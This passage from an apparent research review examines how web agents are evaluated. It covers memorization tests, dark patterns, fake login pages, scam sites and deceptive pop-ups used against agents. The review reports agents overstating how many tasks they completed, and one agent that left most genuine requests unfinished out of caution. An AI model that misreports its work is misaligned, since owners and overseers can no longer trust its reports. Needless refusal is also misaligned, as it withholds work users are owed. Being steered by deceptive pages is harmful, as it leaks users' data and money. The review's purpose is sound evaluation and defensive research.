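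The double-click rule hurt performance the most, lowering scores by 28 points when the page carried no notice of it. The agents' average number of steps rose from 62 to 91, close to the limit of 100, and some kept repeating actions that had no effect. They were following the general convention that one click activates a button. The memory hypothesis predicts the same behaviour, but the agents could not have memorized these websites, which were new to them. Putting the new rule on the page recovered only 5 of the 28 points, so the agents often overlooked the notice or failed to act on it.

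The agents were also poor judges of their own success. In the worst condition, they reported completing 5.3 times as many tasks as they had. An owner who relied on those reports would not know that the website had changed.

### Changed defaults and other manipulative designs

Dark patterns are interface designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 16 of these designs, using one task per design. The pages resembled popular shopping, video and social media sites.

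The task with the pre-ticked box is the closest test of the changed-default prediction. All four agents built from general models left the box ticked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 noted in their reasoning that it was ticked and decided they didn't need to touch it. They had read the page but failed to consider what the user would want, which is a different error from relying on memory.

The other two agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, stopped to ask the user. Both were built specifically to operate computers, so specialised development can make an agent more careful. A third of the people who did this task alone unticked the box, compared with 80% of those who supervised Operator.

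*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents, running on models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 600 generated tasks, each with and without a dark pattern, and 100 tasks on archived pages from real websites. On the generated pages, the dark patterns worked on the agents 60% to 79% of the time and on people 31% of the time.

Overlooking things does not explain most of the agents' disadvantage. Their average rate for "sneaking", which includes preselected extras, was 70%, compared with 55% for people. For "social proof", such as claims that many others are buying a product, it was 86%, compared with 18% for people. Such claims have to be read to have any influence, so an agent that ignored the page should be relatively safe from them. In the smaller study by Tang and colleagues, all six agents avoided the social-proof design, so the result depends heavily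 on how researchers build the page.

Agents did much better in *SusBench* (2025). Its five agents avoided 62% to 68% of dark patterns, about the same as its 29 human participants, who avoided 67.5%. People did about equally well in the two studies, so overall difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference in the agents' results. Cuvin and colleagues made their generated patterns harder using an agent's attempts, which may have produced traps that work especially well on agents. This can't fully explain the difference, because their agents also fell for 55% to 71% of the patterns on archived pages.

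### Imitations and requests for private data

A plainly designed website can obtain private data from an agent without hidden instructions or a confusing layout. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* (ICML 2026) tested twelve recent models, with three sets of agent software, on generated websites of this kind that used thirty ways of collecting data. Agents running on leading models gave the sites sensitive data even when explicitly instructed not to share it. Automatic filters also had difficulty recognising the sites.

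*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents submit account details to fake login pages. When the user supplied the link and asked the agent to sign in, the rate ranged from 20% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Llama-3.1 8B, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 31%.

Part of that 31% comes from pages at the correct address that lacked an encrypted connection. These made up one-eighth of the test pages, and Opus submitted details to 91% of them. It submitted details to an average of about 23% of the other seven kinds of page.

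The services were fictional, so no model could know their addresses from training. In one condition, Ahmed and colleagues gave the agent the official address and told it to compare that with the page's address. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 72% to 22%, and the model completed more genuine logins. Site-specific knowledge therefore helped, provided the agent checked the current page against it. An agent trained on the real site might benefit in the same way if it had learned the address as well as what the login form looked like.

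#### Scam websites

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence. It rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones, and tested six recent models, though not the strongest of late 2026. Agents took the harmful final step in 11% of scams with GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest rate, and 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the highest.

Sites that impersonate well-known brands and authorities worked less often than the average scam on all six models, at 10% to 23%. If a familiar appearance made agents stop checking, these sites should have worked more often than average. This is only indirect evidence, because the kinds of scam also differ in what they ask for. Agents went ahead in 28% of scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

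The 2% is much lower than the leak rates on imitation login pages. One likely reason is that every ScamWorld site shows a clear sign of fraud before the final step, while an imitation login page may differ from the real one by a single letter in its address.

Many of the agents that fell for a scam had noticed something wrong. In 45% of these cases, they mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them. The direct question may have prompted a closer look, so this doesn't prove they recognised the fraud the first time.

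A one-sentence warning in the user's request reduced successful scams by 24 points across three of the models and lowered completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. The improvement doesn't show why the agents fell for the scams, since a reminder to check might also help an agent that had overlooked the page because of something in its training. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) reports that warnings often failed on altered shopping sites.

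### Are fine-tuned agents easier to deceive?

Comparisons between fine-tuned agents and general models have produced mixed results. *SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models against the same attacks, with 30 tasks for each kind of attack. Deceptive pop-ups succeeded 80% of the time against UI-TARS-1.5 and 77% against Aguvis, two models fine-tuned on interface data, and 87% to 100% of the time against five general models.

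The gap between fine-tuned and general models was larger for deceptive advertisements, which succeeded in 3% of tasks against each fine-tuned model and in 40% to 87% against the general ones. The fine-tuned models may have ignored the advertisements because they had learned to focus on the task. They may also have been less able to follow the advertisements' instructions.

*D-GARA* (2025) reports the opposite pattern on Android. Agents trained for graphical interfaces coped worst with interruptions, while larger general models such as GPT-4o did better.

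The results in *GUI-Robust* (2025) depend on the measure. The fine-tuned model UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 21.6% of normal tasks but only 4.7% of those with anomalies, such as login pop-ups and page errors. The general model Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed almost none of either. Anomalies lowered the fine-tuned model's score for choice of action by 6.5 points and the general model's by 8.5, so the fine-tuned model was not unusually sensitive on that measure.

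None of these studies compares a fine-tuned agent with its own base model, so differences in size, original training and general ability could explain the results. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) includes example runs in which GUI-Owl-7B, after reinforcement learning, recovered from disruptions. Its examples of failure involve different disruptions, so they don't provide a matched comparison.

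In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested the same models before and after web training. But they measured whether the agents would carry out a user's harmful request on pages that were not hostile. The models date from 2024.

| Model | WebArena-Lite success, before and after | Harmful tasks carried out, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% |
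| GLM-4 9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% |

All three agents carried out more harmful tasks after training, even though the training data contained only ordinary tasks. Llama's refusal rate fell from 32% to 8%. The other two refused slightly more often, so at least part of their increase in harmful tasks probably came from being better at using websites. A study of hostile pages would have to separate the effects of fewer refusals and better website use from those of site memory.

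### Why does a clean score say so little about safety?

A test on clean pages contains nothing suspicious, so an agent that inspects every box and address gets the same score as one that inspects none. The problem is worse on familiar websites, where a fully memorized route also works. Even on new websites, a clean test measures only whether the agent can finish the task when nobody is trying to mislead it.

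| Test | Completed on clean pages | Deceived on hostile pages |
|---|---|---|
| DECEPTICON, six agents | 99–100% of tasks | 60–79% |
| CredLeakBench, seven models, link supplied by user | 86–99.9% of genuine logins | 20–77% |
| ScamWorld, six models | 94–100% of tasks | 11–35% |

In both CredLeakBench and ScamWorld, the model that was safest on hostile pages had the lowest score on clean ones. In CredLeakBench, Claude Sonnet 5 leaked the least but left 14% of genuine logins unfinished, while Gemini 3.6 Flash finished almost all of them but leaked details to 41% of the imitation pages. The gap in ScamWorld is small, as GPT-5.6 Luna scored 94%, missing about three of the 53 legitimate tasks.

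Caution can lower a clean score because automatic benchmarks usually have no user to answer an agent's questions. An agent that stops to ask about a pre-ticked box may fail a task that another agent passes by ignoring the box. A low score is not proof of safety either. When Ahmed and colleagues asked agents to sort an inbox rather than sign in, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked details in only 2% of phishing cases but left 88% of the genuine requests unfinished.

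## How can an evaluator tell memory from skill?

An evaluator can test whether an agent relies on memory by changing something the agent might have memorized, keeping the task the same, and comparing the drop in the agent's score with the drop in the base model's.

### Six tests and what they rule out

Suppose a developer has trained an agent on one online shop that runs on Magento. An evaluator could test it in six ways:

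| Test | A good score rules out reliance on | The agent could still be relying on |
|---|---|---|
| New task on the same shop | stored answers and click sequences for a particular task | the shop's addresses, menus and button positions |
| Redesigned version of the shop | whatever the redesign changed, such as button positions | whatever it left alone, such as address formats |
| Another shop that runs on Magento | the first shop's products and categories | Magento's menus and address formats |
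| Shop that runs on other software | details of Magento | habits that suit shops |
| Site in another domain, such as travel | habits that suit shops | the base model's earlier exposure to that travel site |
| Site built for the test | earlier exposure to that site | its resemblance to sites the agent knows |

Good scores are more informative towards the bottom of the table, and poor scores towards the top. A much lower score on the redesigned shop suggests that the new design caused the drop, whereas failure on a travel site could have many causes. An evaluator looking for memorization should therefore start with a redesign, but testing for general skill requires new sites.

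Many papers on WebArena use only the test in the top row, sometimes with great care. *MemoWM* (2026) describes putting tasks and addresses into a standard form, removing training tasks that match or closely resemble test tasks, and checking a sample by hand. It also states the remaining limitation: "Training and evaluation still share the website environment."

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues give a rule for choosing a test: the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the test should differ from its training data. They distinguish four levels of generality:

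- An agent for one fixed kind of problem needs only new examples of it.
- An agent for one task in a changing world, such as booking flights, also needs a test that includes likely changes, such as a new page layout.
- An agent for a whole domain needs tasks of kinds it has not seen.
- An agent for several domains needs new domains.

Only five of the 17 benchmarks reviewed had a suitable held-out set or a plan to add one. Of the eight meant to cover a whole domain, only one had either.

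Kapoor and colleagues use "domain" more broadly than the table does, counting all of web browsing, including the travel site, as one domain. By their rule, a university's Canvas agent needs the top two tests in the table, while an agent sold for use on any website needs the tests on new sites further down.

### Subtracting the base model's fall

If T is the trained agent's success rate and B is the base model's, the effect of familiarity is

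(T_familiar − T_unfamiliar) − (B_familiar − B_unfamiliar)

The second bracket estimates how much harder the unfamiliar pages are for a model without the training. For Qwen-3 4B, which Ishmam and Marino trained on version 1 of TimeWarp's imitation websites and tested on version 5, the result is

(23.0 − 9.7) − (22.0 − 18.8) = 10.1 points

The trained agent's score fell by 13.3 points between the two versions and the base model's by 3.2, so the greater difficulty of version 5 explains only about a quarter of the trained agent's fall. (The Mind2Web calculation for new websites also came to 10.1, which is a coincidence.)

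The measure combines four success rates, each with its own error. If those errors are independent, the measure's standard error with 103 test goals is about 7.6 points, so a result of 10.1 could easily be chance. The true standard error is probably smaller, because all four rates come from the same goals and the agent attempted each goal three times. Results for individual goals would allow a more precise calculation.

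Swapping the versions, so that the agent trains on version 5 and is tested on version 1, gives a similar measure of 9.7 points. The two measures average 9.9, the same figure as comparing the two trained agents directly, because the base model's scores cancel out. A developer who trains one copy of a model on each version therefore doesn't need to test the base model.

#### What the measure assumes

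The base model's score can correct for difficulty only if it is high enough to fall. Before training, Llama-3.1 8B completed less than 1% of TimeWarp's goals on versions 1 and 5. Its result of 11.4 points is therefore almost entirely the drop in the trained agent's score, with almost no correction for difficulty.

The measure also assumes that a harder page takes the same number of points from a strong agent as from a weak one. Suppose a redesign halves everyone's success rate, taking the base model from 20% to 10% and the trained agent from 60% to 30%. The measure would be 20 points, even though both agents lost the same proportion. (These figures are invented.)

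The measure doesn't capture general damage from training. Training the thinking variant of Qwen-3 4B on version 1 lowered its score on that version by 14.5 points, yet the measure is only 0.7 points. An evaluator should therefore publish all four scores.

The measure captures only what fine-tuning added, so it misses anything the base model already knew about a site. It also cannot separate facts about one site from habits that suit a style of design. Separating those still requires testing the agent on an unfamiliar site in the same style.

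#### A newer result with much smaller gaps

In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (October 2026), Ishmam and Marino trained three newer open models only on TimeWarp's version 6 and compared several training methods, including their own, WebKD. In WebKD, GPT-5.5 finds the first mistake in an agent's failed attempt and rewrites the steps from there on, imitating the agent's writing style.

Their table provides everything the measure needs. Here the unfamiliar score is the average over versions 1 to 5, and the results are in points:

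| Training on version 6 | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning bare actions | 0.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Cloning full responses | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.8 | −2.7 | 6.4 |
| WebKD | 3.8 | 0.9 | 5.0 |

The average is 2.3 points, far below the 10 points for Qwen-3 4B. Eleven of the twelve results are positive, which suggests a small real effect. But most are at most about one or two standard errors, and the results in each column share the same base-model scores, so they aren't independent. Ishmam and Marino conclude that a change of version "costs little" after training.

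This result is encouraging for trained agents, but it doesn't overturn the earlier one. The newer models may memorize less, or agents may pick up few bad habits from version 6's design. TimeWarp's original agents also showed little sign of memory after cloning bare actions from version 6. Training the newer models on version 1 would help separate the two explanations. Both Qwen models also scored below 2% on every version before training, so their results have the same weakness as Llama's.

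GPT-5.5 scored between 68.0% and 71.8% on each of the six versions, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. It did as well on 2001-style pages as on modern ones, which it has probably seen far more often. It is not one of the strongest models of late 2026, and its score without web training is unknown.

### Why is 15 websites a small sample?

Tasks on the same website tend to succeed or fail together. An agent that can't operate a hotel site's date picker will fail most bookings there, so a tenth booking task adds little information beyond the first nine.

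Survey statisticians correct for correlation between results on the same site with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per site and ρ is that correlation. With 300 tasks on 15 sites, m is 20. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 300 tasks provide about as much information as 62 independent ones (300 / 4.8).

| Tasks | Websites | Equivalent independent tasks | Standard error at 50% success |
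|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 62 | 6.3 points |
| 600 | 15 | 68 | 6.1 points |
| 300 | 136 | 242 | 3.2 points |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 2.9 points |

Doubling the tasks on the same 15 sites barely helps. The equivalent number of independent tasks cannot exceed the number of sites divided by ρ, however many tasks an evaluator adds. That limit is 75 for 15 sites and 30 for WebArena's six sites, although WebArena has 812 tasks.

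The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but the true value is unlikely to be zero. Akkil and colleagues tested OpenAI's Operator on their revised WebVoyager, which has 35 tasks for each of most of its websites. Operator scored 68.6% overall. If the tasks were independent, a site's score would have a standard error of about 8 points around that figure, but Operator scored 35% on Booking.com, more than four standard errors below it.

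This correction matters when the aim is to predict how an agent will do on other websites. The university with the Canvas agent cares about only one site, so adding more Canvas tasks does improve its estimate. The formula treats the test sites as a random sample, although benchmark designers usually pick popular ones. It also applies to the difference measure. TimeWarp has three websites, which may be enough to find an effect on those sites but not to estimate its usual size across the web.

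### Hiding the target

An agent that reads the page should behave differently if the button it needs disappears. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Agent-ScanKit* on eleven open agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on phone screens. They took steps each agent had got right and either covered the target with a black patch or erased it and filled the gap from the surrounding pixels.

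| Agent | Accuracy lost, target covered | Accuracy lost, target erased |
|---|---|---|
| Aguvis-7B | 13.3 points | 1.8 points |
| OS-Genesis-8B | 7.4 points | 7.7 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 44.9 points | 27.2 points |
| OS-ATLAS-Pro-7B | 44.8 points | 42.6 points |

All eleven agents still got more than half of the steps right when the target was hidden from the picture, and Aguvis-7B got 98% right. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly retrieve what they learned in training.

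The test does not support so strong a conclusion. A black patch shows the agent where something used to be, and a gap in a row of icons can do the same. The hidden area was 50 pixels, which may leave part of a wide button visible. An agent could also guess from convention. Cheng and colleagues' example of positional memory, that confirm buttons tend to be at the bottom right, is general knowledge about software.

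Another of their tests crops the screenshot to the quarter that contains the target, which moves most targets within the image. OS-Genesis-8B lost 96 points, and about 96% of its clicks stayed close to its original coordinates. An agent that had memorized the target's position would behave this way, but so could one that reads each element's coordinates from a text outline supplied with the screenshot. An evaluator therefore has to change the text along with the picture.

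None of these results includes the agents' base models or separates familiar apps from unfamiliar ones. Adding both comparisons would turn the check into a test of site-specific memorization.

#### Replacing the whole page

In a more drastic check, the evaluator keeps the instruction but shows the agent a page from an unrelated website, which avoids the problem of leftover clues. An agent that reads the page should go back, look for the right site or report a problem. If it issues `click('a2157')`, the correct action on the original page, it is probably relying on memory.

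The evaluator should make the swap at the first step, since later the agent could copy an element number from its own history. Choosing targets with unusual numbers or positions also makes a lucky guess less likely. Running the base model on the same pages would show whether the memory came from fine-tuning.

Records of ordinary runs can also provide evidence of skill. *InfiniteWeb* compares an agent's runs before and after training on generated websites, using only tasks that the base model always failed and the trained agent always completed. One task was to change a code editor's language to Arabic. The base model scrolled through the list and gave up after five steps. The trained agent tried typing, scrolling and clearing the box, and found the option within 15 steps. The paper counts this persistence as a general skill.

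### Renaming identifiers

Renaming an element tests whether an agent relies on the old name, but some names also carry useful information. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (2025) distinguishes between changing a name in a computer program slightly while keeping its meaning and replacing it with gibberish.

An evaluator could change the identifier `search-button` on a web page to `find-button` or `x7q2`. An agent that reads the code should cope with `find-button`, so a large drop in success rate after that change would suggest that the agent had memorized the old selector. A drop with `x7q2` is harder to interpret because the change also removes a real clue about what the button does.

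Element numbers such as a25 are better for this purpose because they carry almost no meaning. An evaluator can shuffle them at random every time a page loads. An agent that reads the labels should perform almost as well as before, while an agent that has memorized the numbers will click the wrong elements.

StressWeb's setting with decoys and broken-up text is close to a renaming test because Bai and colleagues also changed elements' attributes. But the agents they tested had no site-specific memory for the renaming to disrupt. The researchers can adjust the strength of the disturbances, and a version that changed only the attributes would help compare a trained agent with its base model.

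### Live sites, frozen copies and generated sites

| Test site | Realism | Drift | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live website | highest, including CAPTCHAs and regional differences | pages change and tasks expire | the site may be in training data, and agents may find answers online |
| Frozen copy | depends on the copy, often without pop-ups or delays | none, unless the evaluator adds it | high once the copy is public |
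| Generated website | depends on the generator | none | low at first, but higher after release or if developers train on similar sites |

Live websites are the most realistic, but two evaluators who use them may not be giving the same test. Akkil and colleagues note that ESPN's home page can show different sports in different countries, and visitors in the European Union may have to deal with a cookie banner first. They also found more than 75 WebVoyager tasks with fixed dates that eventually pass. They replaced those dates with relative ones, such as "20 days from now", which keeps the tasks possible and makes their difficulty more consistent.

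*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues) uses frozen copies of 11 popular sites, such as Amazon and Gmail, with all prices, messages and dates fixed. The copies leave out logins and CAPTCHAs, but an evaluator can switch on delays and errors. An evaluator can also hide ARIA labels, which describe elements to screen readers and often appear in the accessibility tree. Hiding them removes real information, as gibberish names do.

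Anyone can visit REAL's copied websites, and Garg and colleagues offer them for training as well as testing, which weakens REAL as a memory test. A high score in late 2026 could come from an agent that has practised on the copies. Knowledge of the original sites could also help, because the copies imitate their layouts and workflows.

Generated sites can avoid both problems, at least at first. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to plan, build and refine a separate website for each task. The agents also added pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and network delays, which most frozen copies lack. A final agent then tested each task by following its intended solution in a real browser, and 934 of 1,260 passed. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the models tested, at 75.9%. The study included no model from the second half of 2026.

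The same pipeline made all 934 WebForge sites, so they may share a style, and an agent suited to that style could do well on all of them, even though having one site per task seems to solve the sample-size problem. Several groups now train agents on generated websites. If the coding agents that build these sites produce similar pages, a new generated site may be more familiar to the trained agents than it looks. Yuan and colleagues also plan to release their benchmark, and developers could then train on it directly.

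A private redesign of a frozen site would be a good compromise. TimeWarp keeps its websites' data separate from their page designs, and Ishmam and Marino say new designs are easy to add. An evaluator could write a seventh version, keep it secret and reuse the existing tasks. The familiar and unfamiliar pages would then have the same content, and the developers could not have trained on the new design.

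### What if nobody knows the training sites?

To make any of these comparisons, an evaluator must know which pages are familiar to the agent, and outsiders often don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial vendors often don't say where their training data comes from. A published cutoff date helps only partly. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify such dates, and that later training and web search make them less meaningful.

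A private site built for the test solves part of the problem. If no developer has seen it, a good score can't come from memory of that site, whatever else was in the training data. But the site supplies only the unfamiliar-site score for the difference measure. An outsider can therefore show that a commercial agent has skill, but not how much it has memorized about other sites.

Keeping a test site private is also hard. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes having a trusted third party run tests on private data, but says this creates significant bottlenecks. With a commercial web agent, the developer's servers normally receive every page the agent reads, so the first test run may reveal the site to the developer. An evaluator would need either an agreement that the developer will not keep or train on those pages, or a fresh site for each round of testing.

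*Benchmark Contamination* notes that even fresh tests have limits, because an agent with web access could find one that went online the same morning. It suggests planting canaries, unique strings that have no other source. On a private shop site, a canary could be an invented product name. If a later model produces the name without visiting the shop, the site has probably leaked.

#### Asking the model without a browser

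Evaluators can also look for memory by asking a model to fill in something it shouldn't be able to guess. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hides part of each written test question and asks Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to reconstruct it. The paper suggests that patterns in some questions may have made the missing part easier to guess.

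An evaluator could adapt this to websites by asking a closed model, with no browser, for the address of a certain page on WebArena's shop or the menu that leads to it. This requires no access to the weights or training data. A correct answer would show that the model can recall the fact, but not that it uses the fact when it can see the page. A wrong answer wouldn't rule out memorization, because details learned from recordings of clicks may come out only when the model is operating a browser. The evaluator would also have to ask about details specific to WebArena's copies of the sites, since its shop and GitLab site use widely available software that the model may have learned about elsewhere.

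#### What developers could publish

The most useful record would be a list of the websites in an agent's fine-tuning data, with the number of tasks or attempts on each. It should include copies of real websites, such as those in WebArena and REAL, and the programs that generated any synthetic sites. A developer could publish the list in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. An evaluator could not choose held-out websites from a general phrase such as "public web data".

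A site's platform matters as well as its address, because two shops with different names and products can run on the same version of Magento and have identical management menus. Comparing their domains would not reveal this overlap.

A list of training sites can't cover everything a model has seen, because the original training data of a large language model probably includes pages from most popular websites and instructions for using many of them. For popular sites, an evaluator can realistically aim to find out what the web-agent training added, which requires the developer to run the base model on the same test. If a developer doesn't want to reveal its training sites, it could give the list to an independent evaluator, who could choose the test sites and publish only the scores.

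### A reporting checklist

A report on a web agent's performance should include:

- **Training sites:** the websites, platforms and site generators in the fine-tuning data, or a statement that the developer has not disclosed them.
- **Type of test:** whether it used new tasks, a redesign, new sites, new domains or a site built for the purpose, and whether that site was public.
- **Sample:** the number of websites as well as tasks, the score on each site, and an error estimate that allows for tasks on the same site being related.
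- **Comparison:** the trained agent's and the base model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar pages, with the same tasks and software.
- **Conditions:** the site version or test date, the country, any tasks removed, and the rules for retries and human help.
- **Grading:** who or what judged success, and whether the same judge supplied rewards during training.
- **Run records:** the pages, actions and search queries from each run. Wang and colleagues, who studied leaked answers, found that commercial research agents typically return only a summary and links, which makes leaks hard to detect.
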